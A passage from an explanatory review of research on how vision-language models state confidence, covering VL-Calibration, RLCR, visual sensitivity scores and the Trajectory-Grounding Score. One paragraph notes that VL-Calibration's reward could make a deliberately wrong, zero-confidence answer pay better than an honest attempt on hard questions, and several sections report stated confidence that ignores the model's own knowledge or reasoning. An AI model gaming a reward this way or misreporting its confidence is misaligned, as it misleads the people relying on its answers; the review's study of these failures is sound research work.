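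Stated confidence is sometimes informative in larger models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.966 for a Gemini model's stated confidence on a task that involved finding items in screenshots. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test for language models, the calibration error was 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.20 for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither result involves degraded photographs.

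Stated confidence can also be a better guide to correctness than answer probability on undamaged images. Dang and colleagues tested four open models on MMMU-Pro and found an AUROC of 0.58–0.78 for stated confidence but only 0.32–0.57 for answer probability. Ferdous's advice to prefer answer probability may therefore hold for naming dishes but not for harder questions.

### Why the two numbers differ

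Ferdous suggests that stated confidence is a learned way of talking, and that a small model settles on a stock reply of about 0.90. Borszukovszki and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings rewards confident-sounding answers. Neither study tests its explanation. The "85" in Ferdous's example reply may also have contributed to the high numbers.

Experiments on text-only questions come closer to a test. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, so the model's internal activity contained useful information about its likely mistakes. But the two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions in that activity. In Mistral-7B,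 for example, shifting the activity along a direction associated with stated confidence moved the average stated confidence on mathematics from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. This supports the idea that the model has information about its mistakes that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Ferdous asked for the answer and the confidence in one reply, which may make the stated confidence less reliable. Miao and Ungar found that, with such prompts, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy in the model's activations were partly opposed.

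In Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence reflects some evaluation of the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this model in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on text questions. When they copied internal activity from the position just after the answer in a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. Activity at that position also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did. A 27B model may evaluate its answers this way while a 2B model repeats a stock figure, but nobody has run these experiments on VLMs with degraded photographs.

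### Poor sight or a prior?

Even a perfect AUROC wouldn't show whether a model answered wrongly because it couldn't make out the image or because it relied on a prior. When GPT-4V missed the tag on the sheep, the noise may have hidden the tag, or "nothing unusual" may be the model's default answer about sheep.

Neither degradation study separates these causes. Ferdous uses random answer options, so no dish is the usual answer. This makes poor perception the more likely cause, but a model may still favour certain names. Asking the same questions with a black image would reveal such preferences. VLM-UQBench tests whether uncertainty scores can detect a bad image or a vague question, but not whether they can identify which one caused the uncertainty.

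Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, uses degradation in a way that gets closer to the cause. Zhang blurs only the part of the image that the question asks about and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

VSI = Σ p × ln(p / p′)

Here p is a token's probability with the original image, p′ is its probability after blurring, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If "yes" drops from 95% to 80% and "no" takes up the rest, the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is 0.09. If "yes" drops from 99% to 98%, the VSI is 0.003.

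Across six open models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the questions had a VSI below 0.05. In six of Zhang's examples, three models all gave the wrong answer with a probability above 0.99, and blurring the relevant region changed almost nothing. Answer probability alone can't distinguish such an error from a confident misreading of the region, because it comes from a single run on one image.

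But a low VSI doesn't prove that the model ignored the region. A blurred spoon may still look like a spoon, or the rest of the table may imply one. Zhang answers that, on a set of low-VSI questions, classifiers trained on the vision encoders' output could tell blurred images from clean ones 72–79% of the time. But a classifier can detect blur even when the spoon is still recognizable. When Zhang blurred the whole image instead, in a test with Qwen3-VL-8B, VSI stayed below 0.05 for only 6% of the questions, so the model did use the image in general.

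VSI was also an unreliable guide to errors. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the fifth of questions with the lowest VSI wrong and none of the fifth with the highest. On another, it got 15% and 25% wrong, respectively. Some insensitive errors may still be perception errors, because a model that mistakes a fork for a spoon could make the same mistake when the fork is blurred.

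## Training a model to rate its seeing and its reasoning separately

A stated confidence of 30% could mean that the model had trouble reading a label in a diagram, or that it read the label easily but struggled with the geometry. High confidence is just as ambiguous, because a model can reason validly from a misread label. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) therefore trained models to state two confidences, one for what they see in the image and one for their reasoning from it.

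### Rewarding accurate confidence

The method extends RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed for text-only models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Usually a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. RLCR also asks for a confidence q between 0 and 1 and subtracts its squared error:

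reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, and p² grows with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, RLCR's error was 0.09.

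### Two scores and a target for sight

VL-Calibration instructs a VLM to describe the relevant parts of the image, reason from that description, answer, and then analyse its uncertainty. It ends with a visual score and a reasoning score, each from 0 to 10. Dividing them by ten gives v and r, and their harmonic mean is the overall confidence:

c = 2vr / (v + r)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores. The reward then has three parts:

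reward = correct − 2 × (c − correct)² − 0.4 × (v − s)²

The last part needs a target s for the visual confidence, but the training data do not indicate which descriptions are right. Xiao and colleagues estimate the target from the model's own token probabilities. They hide a random 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the description's tokens change, using the same formula (the KL divergence) that Zhang applied to blurred regions. They also compute the average entropy of those tokens with the full image, which is low when the model strongly favours one token at each step. The visual certainty of the description is

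S = log(average KL divergence) − log(average entropy)

Some invented figures for a description of a banana's colour show what this rewards:

| How the model arrived at the colour | KL divergence | Entropy | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it from the image | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Supplied it from a prior | 0.02 | 0.2 | −2.3 |
| Found it hard to make out | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Misread it without hesitation | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

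The score distinguishes between colours taken from the image and colours taken from a prior, even though the entropy is the same. But it can't separate a clear reading from a confident misreading, because both depend on the image and have low entropy. On 1,500 descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-4B and judged by Gemini 3 Pro, visual certainty distinguished the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

To get s, the team converts each S to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the others in the same training batch. An average description therefore has a target of about 0.5, even if nearly all the descriptions in the batch are accurate.

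During training, the model writes eight responses to each question, and the ones with above-average rewards become more likely. In below-average responses, training penalizes tokens in the visual description up to 10% more if their visual certainty is low and up to 10% less if it is high.

Because calibration has double weight, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than an honest attempt on hard questions. If we leave out the visual part of the reward, an answer with probability p of being right scores at most p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores zero. RLCR's proof of good incentives uses equal weights, so it doesn't cover this case. The problem seems to have been small in practice, since accuracy rose during training even on the hardest benchmarks.

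### An example with sure reasoning and doubtful sight

Suppose a diagram shows a triangle with one angle clearly marked 70° and another marked with a smudged number that could be 50° or 60°. The question asks for the third angle. The model reads the smudged number as 50° and subtracts both angles from 180° to get 60°. The arithmetic is certain, so r is 1.0, but the reading is doubtful, so v should be low. If v is 0.2, the overall confidence is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6.

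If the visual target s is 0.3, the rewards are:

| Stated v and r | Overall confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −1.94 |

Claiming to have read the label clearly pays only if the answer is right more than about 70% of the time.

Scores of 1.0 for sight and 0.2 for reasoning would give the same overall confidence of 0.33. The model therefore can't learn which score to lower from the part of the reward that compares overall confidence with correctness, only from the visual target.

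### Results on Qwen3-VL

Xiao and colleagues trained models on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on 13 benchmarks, most of them mathematical. They retrained the rival methods on the same base models, and RLCR was the strongest rival.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| with RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
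| with VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| with RLCR | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| with VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The untrained models' stated confidence ranked answers barely better than chance, much as it did for the small model on photographs of food. Comparing against these models overstates what the two scores contribute, because when an overconfident model becomes more accurate, its calibration error falls even if its confidence stays the same. The 4B model's 21-point rise in accuracy could account for about two thirds of its fall in calibration error. RLCR is a fairer comparison because its accuracy is only two to three points below that of the models trained to give two scores.

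The gains were also uneven. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model's calibration error was 0.335, almost the same as the best rival's 0.340. On MathVista, its accuracy was four points below the best rival's.

The team then added the parts of the method one at a time to the 4B model:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
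| Target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Target from KL divergence only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, with adjusted token penalties | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two scores did not help by itself, as the harmonic mean would suggest, since it treats both scores the same. The visual target accounts for most of the gain in calibration, but it has to be a good one. When the team hid only 20% of the image to compute it, the calibration error was 0.188 and accuracy was 65.0%, both worse than with no visual target. Hiding the whole image gave an error of 0.142, so a partly hidden image was a better comparison than an empty one, as long as enough of it was hidden.

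### Does the visual score follow the image?

The team checked 1,000 responses by hand to see whether the model had perceived the image correctly. Before training, the 4B model's visual confidence averaged 0.91 when its perception was correct and 0.74 when it was wrong. Xiao and colleagues show in the published version of the paper that training changed these averages to 0.79 and 0.36. This is the best evidence that the visual score measures the model's confidence in what it sees.

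In another test, they removed the images from DynaMath, a benchmark of mathematical questions with figures that a program generates:

| Model | Average confidence with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| with RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| with VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

VL-Calibration produced by far the largest drop, to an average confidence of 0.218 without the images. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some answers must have kept a confidence of about 0.7 or more. The paper didn't report accuracy without images, so we can't tell how low the confidence should have been. It also didn't test wrong images, which earlier experiments found to be harder than missing ones.

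### Errors that stayed confident

Xiao and colleagues also reviewed wrong answers whose overall confidence was above 0.40, again within a sample of 1,000. They sorted these errors into three groups. Visual hallucination, in which the model reported something that was absent or misperceived, was the largest. The others were flawed reasoning and reliance on priors over the image. The paper gives no share for any group, but it does give their average scores:

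| Cause of the error | Visual confidence | Reasoning confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual hallucination | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Flawed reasoning | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Reliance on priors | 0.39 | 0.64 |

A threshold of 0.40 is low for "overconfident" errors. A perfectly calibrated model gets 55% of its answers wrong when its confidence is 0.45, so some of these errors may not reflect poor calibration. The averages in the table imply that average overall confidence was at most 0.64 in every group, far below the 94% for the yellow banana.

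The difference between the first and last rows matters more for telling reliance on a prior from a perception error. The model's visual confidence was low, and lower than its reasoning confidence, when it relied on a prior, but high when it misperceived the image. Both results fit the visual target, which is low for a description that doesn't depend on the image and high for a confident misreading. But these are averages over groups of unknown size, and the paper doesn't report whether the people who sorted the errors could see the scores.

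### Does confidence depend on what the model wrote?

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that a model's stated confidence depends very little on its reasoning trace, and that calibration training can weaken that dependence further. They mainly tested VL-Calibration. Their work builds on *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025), which found that text-only models' stated confidence hardly depended on the models' own answers.

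In their first experiment, they replaced one part of a trace and compared the model's probabilities for each confidence score before and after. When they replaced the visual description, confidence stayed nearly the same in about 40% of cases for the untrained 4B model and in 82–90% for the VL-Calibration version.

That stability isn't necessarily a fault, because confidence should stay the same when one accurate description replaces another. The instructions asked for replacement descriptions that were worded differently but were still consistent with the image and led to the same answer. For VL-Calibration, the team also averaged the changes in the two scores, and a new visual description should have little effect on the reasoning score. For the other trained methods, including RLCR, the paper's appendix reports that calibration training made confidence somewhat more dependent on the trace.

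A second experiment examined whether confidence fell after words of doubt such as "wait" and "let me recheck". These appeared in 57% of the VL-Calibration model's traces, and confidence did not systematically fall after them. But a recheck can dispel a doubt as well as confirm it, so confidence shouldn't always fall.

### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues propose the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), "trajectory" being their word for the trace. It has two forms. TGS-self is the model's average confidence when it can draw on its own trace, minus its average confidence when the trace is hidden and only the image, question and answer remain. TGS-pair is its average confidence with a good trace minus its average confidence with a flawed one. The calibration errors below are Xiao's figures for the ten benchmarks that both teams used:

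| Model | Calibration error | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| with VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| with VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

A perfectly calibrated model would have a TGS-self of zero, though the team reads a score near zero as a sign that the model ignores its trace, and a negative score as worse. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right. If its confidence is calibrated both with the trace visible and with it hidden, it averages 70% in both cases, because the answers are the same. Individual traces could still raise or lower confidence a lot, but these changes would cancel out.

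The untrained models' positive scores may even reflect a fault. Welch and colleagues found that a trace inflates answer probability for right and wrong answers alike, and it may do the same to stated confidence. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, would better measure whether the model uses its trace.

Hiding the trace may not remove all of its influence either. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B text-only questions, they found that information about confidence passed from the answer's tokens to the position just after the answer, and from there to the confidence figure the model stated. If the answer's tokens in the VLM experiment had already drawn on the trace, the model could still use that information. It is unclear from the description of the masking whether they had.

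### The paired test

TGS-pair is a harder test to dismiss. It uses TGS-Bench, which the team built with 18,295 items for each of three kinds of error. A large VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, received each question with its correct answer and wrote a good description and a good argument. A smaller model then made flawed versions by changing one visual detail or one step of the argument. A simple program changed the answers, for example by replacing "B" with another option. Everything else in the trace stayed the same.

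A TGS-pair of 0.065 means the flaw lowered confidence by an average of 6.5 percentage points. VL-Calibration had the lower score at both sizes, but the difference at 4B is within the margin of error. Both sizes were least sensitive to errors in the visual description, although VL-Calibration has a separate score for the description.

The scores are low partly because the flaws are easy to miss. The typical edit changed only 1.6% of the words in a description and 1.3% of those in an argument. When a separate model, InternVL3.5-8B, had to pick the flawed version in 400 pairs of each kind, it was right 72–76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is consistent with recognising about half of the flaws and guessing on the rest. Still, a model that recognised half of the flaws and dropped its confidence from 90% to 10% each time would score about 0.4, several times the actual figures.

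Another possible defence is that the flawed description or argument still came with the correct answer, so confidence in the answer needn't fall much. This helps explain the low scores of the untrained models, which give a single confidence. It explains less about VL-Calibration's scores, because the team used its visual score for flawed descriptions and its reasoning score for flawed arguments. However, the visual score learned from descriptions the model had written itself, and it may work less well on another model's text.

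The results on GQA, the source of the knife question, are the most damaging for VL-Calibration. After training, the 8B model's TGS-pair fell from 0.145 to 0.011 and its AUROC from 0.610 to 0.600. The 4B model's AUROC also fell slightly, and its calibration error rose from 0.200 to 0.223. The large improvement in ranking on mathematical benchmarks didn't carry over to GQA's questions about everyday photographs.

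The two studies are compatible if the visual score depends mostly on the image and little on the written description. The model can still use the image when it states its confidence, so it could give a low score for a missing or unclear image without checking its own text. That would explain why removing the image had a large effect while falsifying one detail of the description had a small one. The score could help detect poor visual evidence, but it would not be a reliable guide to whether a particular sentence in the trace is true.

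### Comparing attempts at the same question

Yang and colleagues point out that a model can be well calibrated just by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) train against this by comparing attempts at the same question. They penalize the model unless its stated confidence in a right attempt is at least 0.05 higher than in a wrong one. They also penalize it if its confidence doesn't fall when the image is corrupted, and they require a larger fall for heavier corruption. Using both penalties gave the best calibration on all three VLMs tested.

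*CALIBER* (2026), a method for text-only models, instead has the model state its confidence before and after it reasons. The first rating estimates whether the model can solve the question, and the second estimates whether its answer is right. The difference between the two would show how much reasoning changed the model's confidence on each question, which an average such as TGS-self can't show.

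Neither study reports a Trajectory-Grounding Score. The ranking penalty forces confidence to depend on more than the question, but because a right and a wrong attempt always end in different answers, a model could avoid the penalty by judging only the final answer, without checking the description or argument that led to it.
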